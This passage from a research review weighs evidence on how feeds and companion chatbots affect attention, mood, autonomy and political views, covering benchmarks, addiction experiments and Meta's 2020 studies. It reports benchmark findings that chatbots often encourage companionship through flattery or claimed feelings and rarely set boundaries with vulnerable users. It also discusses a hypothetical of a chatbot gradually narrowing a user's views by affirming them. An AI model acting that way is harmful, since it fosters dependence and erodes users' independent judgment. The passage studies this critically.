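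These errors could create false findings or hide real ones. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites a review in which people who misjudged their use by more were also more depressed and lonelier. Part of an apparent link between screen time and unhappiness could therefore arise because unhappier people misremember their use more. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* reports that studies using phone logs typically find little or no correlation between screen time and well-being, while the studies that do find one have mostly relied on self-reports. But *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use* (2026) warns that inaccurate reports can also hide real associations.

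Logs don't rely on people's memory, but they don't record what people meant to do. Three hours of phone use might mean that Sam spent the evening in a way he hadn't planned, or that he watched a film he had been looking forward to. Researchers can ask him beforehand how long he wants to watch, compare his answer with the log, and ask afterwards whether he is glad he spent the time that way. Economists use similar comparisons to estimate self-control problems. But whether he reports regret may depend on when they ask, and the comparison misses any preference shift that has also changed his plans.

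### Examining the feed

Researchers can also use automated accounts to study what a system shows people. They can make two accounts identical except for one interest and see how their feeds diverge, but this can't show how a feed affects people.

Browser extensions can collect what real people see, as in Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* used one to collect private chats. Participants exported their Character.AI conversations, removed anything they didn't want to share and uploaded the rest. Compared with the rest of the sample, the 237 people who did so were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being. The study's supplement is inconsistent about whether they used chatbots more or less intensely. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences with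 a statistical model of who donates chats, but such a model can't correct for traits that nobody measured.

Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, propose a measure of attentional agency, the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. They compare the feed a person gets with the best one the platform could have given them:

pull = value of the actual feed to the user ÷ value of the best feed the platform could build for that user

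Posts further down the feed count for less because fewer people reach them. Suppose the platform estimates that a chisel guide is worth 10 points to Sam, a friend's photo 6 and an advertisement 1. A common set of discounts weights the top three positions at 1, 0.63 and 0.5.

best order for Sam: 10 + (0.63 × 6) + (0.5 × 1) = 14.3

advertisement first: 1 + (0.63 × 10) + (0.5 × 6) = 10.3

Putting the advertisement first gives Sam a pull of 10.3/14.3, or 0.72. A matching measure called push compares what the advertiser gets with the most it could get. If the advertiser cares only about its own advertisement, its push is 1 with the advertisement first and 0.5 in Sam's order.

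This measure allows comparisons between platforms or groups of users, and platforms already calculate most of the numbers. But they infer the values from behaviour, so if Sam can't resist quarrels, a feed full of insults could have a perfect pull of 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that what people attend to can differ sharply from what is good for them, as in addiction. Pull is therefore better at showing when someone else has bought Sam's attention than when he has lost control of it.

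### Examining the chatbot

Chatbots are easier to test than feeds because anyone can send them messages. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each behaviour, one model wrote 500 user messages and another marked the replies, deducting points for specific faults. For example, a reply lost 7 out of 10 points for giving the full answer to a student who had asked only for guidance.

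| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for a crucial missing fact | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respecting an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
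| Encouraging learning | Helping a student without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Newer models didn't always do better. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

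The choice of behaviours is debatable. Someone who has thought hard about two job offers may reasonably ask a chatbot to pick one, and a chatbot that does so loses points even if the person feels free to ignore its choice. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, they often disagreed. Individuals' agreement with the average of the other people was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The marking model agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58, but that average combines marks that often differed. Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and advise companies not to train models to maximise their scores on it.

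Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a test of AI companionship from 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with chatbots. They identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had models write 368 messages illustrating them. In one, a user says that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. Another model then judged whether each chatbot reply to these messages encouraged companionship, for example through flattery or claimed feelings, or maintained boundaries, such as by suggesting human company.

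Kaffee and colleagues tested four models, and all of them encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most of all. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely set boundaries with vulnerable users, while o3-mini did so fairly often, so the results only partly support the paper's conclusion that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. Few replies from any model presented the chatbot as better than people.

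Both benchmarks test how a chatbot answers a single message from an invented user. They can't measure how the answer would affect a real user, who might feel worse after a lecture about dependence.

### From correlation to cause

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of chatbots on loneliness from lonely people's tendency to seek them out, but only if the researchers assign chatbot use itself at random. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the type of conversation, but people chose how much to chat beyond a minimum of five minutes a day. Those who chatted more were lonelier after four weeks, and the experiment can't show which caused which.

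Average loneliness fell during the experiment, but everyone had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain the fall. A group without chatbots would have helped, though its members could easily have used one in another app. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study, and people who stay for a month of daily tasks may differ from those who don't.

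Four weeks is also short compared with the years over which autonomy is supposed to wear away. People may use a new product heavily until the novelty fades, or take months to form a habit. Stopping can also have different effects from starting. An experiment on X found political effects from switching the algorithmic feed on but not from switching it off.

Experiments on social media are also difficult because the effect of leaving an app depends on who else leaves. When a researcher pays Sam to leave, his friends stay and keep arranging their evenings there. The experiment measures the effect of leaving while his friends stay, which may be unpleasant even if everyone would be happier without the app. Researchers could instead assign whole schools or towns to leave together, but they would need many of them.

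Companies could avoid some of these problems by using their own logs and experiments. Outside researchers usually have to recruit volunteers, and many of their studies are too small to detect the effects in dispute.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose researchers give one group a companion, give another group none and compare their average scores. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations, which is roughly how far it would typically stray from the truth by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting one, known as 80% power, they need a true effect about 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. If *d* is the true effect in standard deviations, then:

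*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), so *n* ≈ 16/*d*²

Using 15.7, the unrounded figure, gives these sample sizes:

| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to only about the 52nd percentile, but a study would need 12,600 people in total to have a good chance of detecting it.

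If a study with 100 people per group finds no significant effect, that is weak evidence for either side. If the true effect were 0.05, the study would have had only about a 6% chance of detecting it, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Even if the two groups' averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.28 to 0.28. By contrast, a null result with 6,300 people per group would make an average effect larger than about 0.04 unlikely.

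Small studies can also overstate a loss of autonomy. With 100 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.05, any significant result in the right direction will be more than five times the true effect. If journals are more likely to publish significant results, the published studies will exaggerate the effect.

Researchers can use fewer participants if they measure each person before and after. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first score reduces the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations to about 2,300 per group.

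An average also doesn't show who changed. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that one person in twenty changed by a whole standard deviation and the rest did not change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest. Finding the affected minority requires an even larger sample, and searching through many subgroups until one looks harmed produces false alarms.

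### Harm spread over many conversations

Li and colleagues argue that safety tests have a more basic flaw, which they call trajectory neglect. Testers look for unacceptable individual replies, but some harms may depend on the history of use. In their example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong with it. But over many sessions, the chatbot repeats the interpretations the person accepts, and alternatives become harder for them to consider.

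The woman's conversations about her sister could go the same way, particularly if her companion remembers the earlier ones. Li and colleagues present their example as a possibility to test, and they stress that long use can equally help people. Their argument is a convincing criticism of what companies infer from tests of single replies, but it isn't evidence that the harm occurs. People could also use it to dismiss every null result by saying the study was too short, unless researchers specify in advance what harm they expect and by when.

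Some tests now follow conversations as they develop. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's categories to each reply as a simulated user discloses more. Li and colleagues recommend varying the order of disclosures, the pauses between sessions and the chatbot's memory. But they point out that a simulated user's dependence is not evidence that real people become dependent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classified real chat transcripts, also calls for user interviews and for transcripts that span several sessions.

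A study that could catch this kind of harm might recruit 12,600 adults who already discuss personal problems with a chatbot. Researchers would randomly assign each person one of two equally warm versions. The first would mostly affirm the user's account of a quarrel, as many chatbots do now, and the second would also ask how the other person might see it. At the start, participants would say what they wanted to do, such as make up with a sister. Every month for a year, researchers would check whether they had done it, whom they had asked for advice and how dependent they felt. They would also ask, as Li and colleagues suggest, whether participants understood the purpose of the chatbot's advice, considered real alternatives and felt able to reject it. At the end of the study and again three months later, everyone would work through the same unfamiliar dilemma without a chatbot.

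If harm accumulates, the gap between the groups should widen over the year. A gap that appeared in the first week and stayed the same would suggest a one-off effect, and a shrinking gap would suggest that people adapt. With a single measurement at each point, the study could probably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the end of the year. To detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations after the first month, it would need about 157,000 people in each group.

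Only a large company could easily run a study of that size, and it would have to store a year of people's most private conversations. Li and colleagues recommend getting consent, collecting as little data as possible and storing it for a limited time. They also suggest that the evidence required should depend on the product, so a single-task tool would need much less testing than a companion that people confide in every night.

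## Do feeds take more attention than people mean to give, and make them feel worse?

Sam meant to watch for ten minutes but didn't put his phone down until midnight. We could test whether the extra time matters to him by letting him set a limit at breakfast that would bind him in the evening, then seeing whether he sets one and how much less he watches.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this on about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Each participant installed an Android app that checked every five seconds which other app was open. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. The researchers call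 this "social media use", though it includes all time spent in browsers.

The study defines addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. People can form a habit without having a self-control problem, so the experiment needed a separate treatment for each.

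### Paying people to cut down, and letting them limit themselves

To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The paid group used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. Because the reduction outlasted the payments, the earlier cut had probably weakened the habit.

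To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and an app closed when its time ran out. Some people could override the limit at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't override it at all.

Nobody was paid to set limits, yet 89% of participants set one tight enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had one in the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for another three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they were content with how they spent their time.

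These results partly answer the objection that people may make such plans only because they feel they should. Participants who set limits for the sake of appearances could have quietly dropped them. Most participants kept their limits in place, though they often overrode them. If they had kept strictly to the limits, they would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day. They may have given in to temptation, or the limits may have been too strict. About half of the time participants saved on the six apps went to other apps.

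Participants without either treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. So they mostly foresaw how much they would scroll, including the scrolling they would rather have avoided.

### How much of the time is due to habit, and how much to temptation

The limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Allcott and colleagues treat this as the immediate effect of removing temptation, but temptation also has a delayed effect because it feeds the habit. By their estimates, one extra minute a day in a three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. For someone whose use has settled at a steady level, this gives:

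long-run effect = immediate effect ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the 153 minutes. The same model gives estimates for removing habit formation, alone or together with temptation:

| Scenario | Minutes a day on the six apps |
|---|---|
| As observed | 153 |
| Without self-control problems | 105 |
| Without habit formation | 78 |
| Without either | 54 |

By this estimate, habit formation accounts for about half of all use and self-control problems for nearly a third. The two shares overlap because temptation acts partly by strengthening the habit. Habit is the less worrying of the two, since it may come from learning what an app is good for or from building friendships on it, and Sam could endorse such a habit on reflection.

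The 22 minutes was measured directly, but the 48 minutes depends on the model, and one result fits that model badly. If limits gradually weaken a habit, their effect should grow over time, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. They also tried 19 other versions of the calculation, and most gave a larger effect than 48 minutes.

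Overuse cost each participant only about 22 cents a day by their own valuation, because they valued the extra minutes nearly as much as whatever else they would have done. People can therefore spend a lot more time than they intend without losing much that they value, at least over a few months. The calculation leaves out any long-term effects of the habit, good or bad.

### What has changed since 2020

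In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) keep the estimate of 31% and stress how much people differ. Self-control problems account for more than 100 minutes of use a day for 13% of participants, but less than 10 minutes for 22% (26% in the original paper). In the first survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount.

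The study's age is a limitation, according to the brief. It took place early in the pandemic, when people were using their phones more, and before short videos spread to every large platform. Facebook was the app that participants most wanted to use less, which may no longer be true. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect without that guidance. On the other hand, the estimate rises when the researchers adjust their sample to resemble the American population, and the treatments had similar effects on participants under 30.

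An earlier and smaller experiment by the economist Ruru Hoong also found signs of substantial self-control problems. But the 31% figure comes from one experiment, and it doesn't measure how much of the problem is due to ranking. People might also overuse a chronological feed or a web browser.

### Does a phone make it harder to concentrate?

Besides losing time, people worry that feeds are damaging their ability to concentrate, even when the phone is in another room. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, looked for such an effect by asking 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. A random half started at once, and the rest started two weeks later so that they could serve as a comparison.

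Participants took a five-minute test in which pictures of cities and mountains gradually faded into one another. They had to press a key for cities but not for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. The first group's accuracy improved by 0.24 standard deviations while it blocked its internet, and the second group's didn't change. When the second group blocked its internet, its accuracy improved by 0.28 standard deviations. Practice can't easily explain this, since both groups took the test equally often. Castelo and colleagues compare the gain to being ten years younger.

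Only 266 participants set up the block, and 119 kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. The main analysis rightly includes people who gave up on the block, but it leaves out those who missed a survey, and they had started with worse attention and mental health. Most participants wanted to use their phones less and knew what the study was about, so they may have tried harder on the test after the two weeks. Participants slept better, spent more time offline and had greater self-control, but Castelo and colleagues couldn't explain the improvement through these changes.

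The block removed maps, email, games and news along with social media, so the result reflects the effect of having the internet on one's phone. Feeds may account for much of that effect or very little. Even a silent phone might be distracting, but *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* reports that some studies replicate this effect and others find none. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) that found a small but real average effect of a phone's presence.

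### Short videos and the shrinking attention span

Research on short videos has found more alarming results. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more tended to have worse attention, with a correlation of −0.38, and worse inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, at −0.41. The correlation with mental health was weaker, at −0.21, and there was no link with self-esteem or body image.

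A correlation of −0.38 is sizeable for psychology, and means that differences in short-video use could statistically account for about 14% of the differences in attention. But the findings about cognition come from only 14 of the studies, all conducted in China according to the American magazine Reason (2025). Across the whole review, 87% of the studies were correlational and the rest compared groups of people. About half adjusted for other differences between people, usually just age and sex, and only a tenth accounted for other social media use.

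The result also depends on what counts as use. The technology site Silicon Canals reports that time spent on the apps had only a weak link to cognition, while scores on addiction-style questionnaires had a much stronger one. This is partly to be expected even if the videos did no harm, because a questionnaire about how hard people find it to stop watching already measures self-control. People with poor impulse control will score badly on both the questionnaire and the measures of cognition.

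People who struggle to concentrate may simply prefer short videos. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lin and others whose survey found the usual correlation between heavy viewing and poor sustained attention. In a longer experiment, the same researchers found no significant change in attention after people watched short videos. One null result can't settle whether the videos harm attention, particularly if the study was small, but experiments like this are what is most needed to test the claim, and there are few of them.

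To test the popular claim that attention spans have been shrinking, researchers would have to give the same test to similar people years apart. The meta-analysis compares heavier and lighter users at one time, and the internet-blocking trial compares people with themselves two weeks apart, so neither can show that people concentrate less well today than in 2005.

The trial also fits poorly with the idea of lasting damage. If attention improves within two weeks of a partial break, the ability to concentrate was probably intact and something was interfering with it. Someone who abandons a video after four seconds may still be able to read for an hour. They have learned that something better may be one swipe away, so their behavior reflects the feed as much as their brain. This is still a problem for autonomy if it keeps them from the reading they want to do, but it is much easier to reverse.

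### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The most notorious study of feeds and mood is also one of the few that changed only what the feed showed. For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from the feeds of almost 700,000 users, so that some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014.

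People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The researchers called this emotional contagion. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, so small that an ordinary study would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

The reaction was much stronger than the size of the effect would explain. Facebook hadn't asked these users for permission and relied on the general data policy they had accepted when they joined. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether people had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out. Many critics objected to the secret attempt to alter people's moods, whether or not it worked. Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation supports that objection, because it treats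 the hidden interference as the basic wrong, whatever the result.

The experiment is weak evidence about feelings because it counted words in people's posts, and someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter did ask people how they felt, but only in the moment. Neither study shows that ranking makes people less happy over months.

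### What happens when people leave

Before the American midterm elections of 2018, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. Participants gained about an hour a day, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who stayed on Facebook.

The same two economists then joined a much larger project with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that everyone would go through deactivation. The experiment therefore measures the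 effect of staying off for five more weeks. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.09). Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. The average change was equivalent to about 4% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

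The benefits of leaving Facebook and Instagram were small. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training and cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook did about 22% as much good and leaving Instagram about 15%. But any improvement in mood from giving up a popular free product is more surprising, because the treatments take effort and are usually designed to make people feel better.

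Earlier trials had mostly found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues list seven in which people gave up social media for at least a week, with an average effect of 0.11 when more precise trials are given more weight. The largest estimate, 0.47, came from a study of 140 people. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects, though the trials also differed in which apps people gave up and for how long.

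Tracking software on some of the participants' phones showed that those who left Instagram spent all of the time this freed on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on other apps, and reduced their total phone use by only 9 minutes a day. The experiment therefore mostly compares using one app with using others. If all of them lower people's mood, it would miss much of the harm. And if Instagram's effect is real, it must come from something about Instagram itself, because those who left it didn't spend any more time offline.

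Heavy users didn't benefit significantly more from leaving than light users did, which counts against the idea that every minute on a platform does harm. People who were more involved in politics didn't clearly benefit more either, so the election may not explain the effect.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week may be the ones who would miss it least. The researchers adjusted for many known differences, but they can't rule out others. They also analysed the same data with ordinary correlational methods, comparing heavier and lighter users or following people over time. These methods gave wrong answers in unpredictable ways, sometimes suggesting benefit where the experiment had found harm. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 71 studies of short videos.

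### The ranking, the platform or the phone?

The experiments removed very different things:

| What changed | For how long | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook withheld some emotional posts | 1 week | 0.02 at most, in the words people wrote |
| People left Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| People left Facebook, 2020 | 5 extra weeks | 0.06 |
| People left Instagram, 2020 | 5 extra weeks | 0.04, uncertain |
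| Payments cut use of six apps by 56 minutes a day | 3 weeks | 0.09 |
| People tried to block the internet on their phones | 2 weeks | About 0.27 |

The last figure is a rough conversion. Castelo and colleagues report an improvement in well-being of 0.46, but they divide by how much people's changes varied, while the usual method divides by how much people differed from one another. Using their averages and standard errors to convert the gain over the comparison group to the usual unit gives about 0.27. They also found that symptoms of depression fell by more than they typically do with antidepressants. This comparison makes the phone block look better than it should, because drug trials subtract the improvement that patients show on a placebo, and there is no placebo for a break from the internet.

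The results in the table suggest that removing more may do more good. Blocking the phone's internet got people to socialise, exercise and spend time outdoors, while people who left Instagram just switched to another feed. But the trial with the largest effect was small, and its participants were eager to cut down and knew what the researchers hoped to find. The experiments in the lower rows don't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who left Facebook lost their friends' photos and birthday reminders along with the algorithm.

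In the experiment that paid people to use six apps less, the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. So cutting down may improve concentration more than mood, which would fit the evidence on self-control better than the idea that feeds make people miserable.

Other trials suggest that people needn't give up their phones entirely to benefit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment in which people either stopped using their phones for a week, used them for an hour a day less, or carried on as usual. Both changes increased life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, and four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut down. However, participants reported their own phone use, which people often do inaccurately.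 In a trial with 111 university students, cutting phone use to less than two hours a day also improved self-reported mental health (Dale, Haider and colleagues, 2025, *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability*).

### The dispute over adolescents

The fiercest argument is about people too young to have taken part in most of these experiments. The American psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that social media has done much to damage young people's mental health, especially girls'. They point out that young people's distress rose as smartphones and social media spread. In an American survey, psychological distress among people aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

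In the 2020 experiment, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, more than twice the estimate for any other group. But Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the differences between the groups were borderline statistically significant. Leaving Facebook benefited people over 35 more than younger people.

Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time in 2004 and 2005, so the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare students who already had access with students who didn't. They estimate that access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so if the estimate is right, a social network can do harm without a ranking algorithm, perhaps because students compare themselves with one another.

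Sceptics reply that most of the evidence about teenagers is correlational. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in 2024 that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently, and that this could produce the correlations. Many other things also changed between 2008 and 2022. Newer reviews haven't resolved this. Nguyen and colleagues found that the correlations for short videos were similar in young people and adults, but only 27% of the studies they reviewed were of young people. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Association between short-form video use and mental health*, set out to separate problematic use from routine use because earlier studies had contradicted one another.

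According to *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, researchers often find correlations of similar size but draw opposite conclusions from them. Some infer that digital media may harm well-being, while others see no meaningful effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether experiments on individuals can show how much social media has harmed mental health. For people aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram for five weeks produced an improvement about 17% as large as the decline in mental health since 2008, but that doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline. Its share could be much larger if social media changed how a whole generation spends its time, because one person leaving can't undo that. Some users say they would prefer that everyone quit. The share could also be close to zero if the benefit of leaving fades after a few weeks or if the decline has other causes.

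School phone restrictions come closer to testing the collective effect, because classmates lose their phones together. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that such restrictions can improve students' well-being, academic performance or both. These studies are quasi-experimental, meaning they compare schools or periods whose rules differ but were not randomly assigned. They also test restrictions on phones as a whole, and only during lessons and breaks, so students can still use their feeds after school.

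Neither the 2020 deactivation experiments nor the study of self-control problems included anyone under 18. Allcott and colleagues suspect that teenagers form habits more easily and are less aware of their own lapses. If so, the adult figures would understate the problem. They add that the benefits may also be greater for teenagers, particularly those who can't find people like themselves nearby.

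## Do feeds change political views or divide people?

A feed that keeps Sam up too late mostly harms Sam, but one that changes his politics also affects other people through his vote. The best-known account of how this might happen is *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by the activist Eli Pariser. In this account, if Sam mostly clicks on posts he agrees with, the software shows him more of them, and in time he sees little else. His opinions harden because nobody challenges them, and he thinks worse of people who disagree. An "echo chamber" is similar, but people can also create one themselves by choosing like-minded friends.

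Researchers usually measure political division as affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They often use a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. This gap and people's opinions on issues can change independently. For example, a person can move to the right on immigration without liking left-wing people any less.

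### How one-sided are feeds?

In 2020, Facebook users in the United States typically saw more posts from politically like-minded sources than from opposed ones, but few saw only like-minded sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all of the country's active adult users. The researchers classed friends, pages and groups as like-minded, opposed or neither, using a Facebook model's estimates of each user's politics. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposed ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and slightly more users got less than a quarter.

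Most of those posts were not about politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%. A like-minded source might be a cousin who shares the user's politics but posts about other things.

Ranking explains only a little of this lean. In an experiment from the same year, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 48.1% in a chronological one, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The algorithmic feed also had slightly more posts from opposed sources. For political posts alone, the algorithm seems to have shown people less like-minded content than the chronological feed did, according to supplementary results from that experiment cited in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. The lean must come largely from whom people befriend and follow.

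### The 2020 election experiments

Even a mild lean could matter if it changed people's minds. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) explains that an often-proposed remedy is to show people less from sources that share their views. Academics and Meta tested this and other feed changes from 24 September to 23 December, as part of the 2020 election project that also paid people to leave Facebook and Instagram.

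For one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and moved some of their freed time to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The switch did not significantly change affective polarisation, views on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

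Nyhan and colleagues tested a remedy for filter bubbles on 23,377 Facebook users. For a random half, the system pushed down posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, which reduced their share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. On a typical day, a person in this group saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. The share from opposed sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and most of the freed space went to sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed.

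Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants after the election on eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarisation, how extreme their views were and whether they believed false claims. They found no measurable effects. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and none of 272 planned comparisons between subgroups was significant. The large number of participants makes this much stronger evidence than a typical null result. People also partly resisted the change. They saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to like, share or comment on the ones they did see.

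Iyer describes a similar result for a group whose Facebook feeds contained no reshared posts. They saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but were no less polarised.

Nyhan and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and most people get only a small part of their political information there, so a big change in the feed may only slightly change the information someone gets. Many participants had also used Facebook for years, and a three-month experiment can't measure the effects of that earlier use. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content but never increased it, and increasing it could do harm even if reducing it does little good.

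### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 such "break-glass" changes during the experiment on chronological feeds. The changes affected the comparison group, who stayed on the algorithmic feed, but the experiment's published paper didn't report them.

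Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or roughly 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout, it would have been about 78 without them. The algorithmic feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but the difference would have been about half as large.

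That calculation is crude, because the measures weren't in force for the whole experiment and the two teams define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes, so their criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding that people's politics stayed the same. But it still affects how far the second finding applies, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment covered the same three months, so the measures presumably affected its participants too.

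Guess and colleagues had already said in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, and they published a letter in reply. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, said Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about them. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, decided that the paper needed no correction but ran an editorial to tell readers about the concern, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. That decision seems about right, because the experiment is good evidence about that autumn but weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary year.

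### What happened when people switched X's algorithm on

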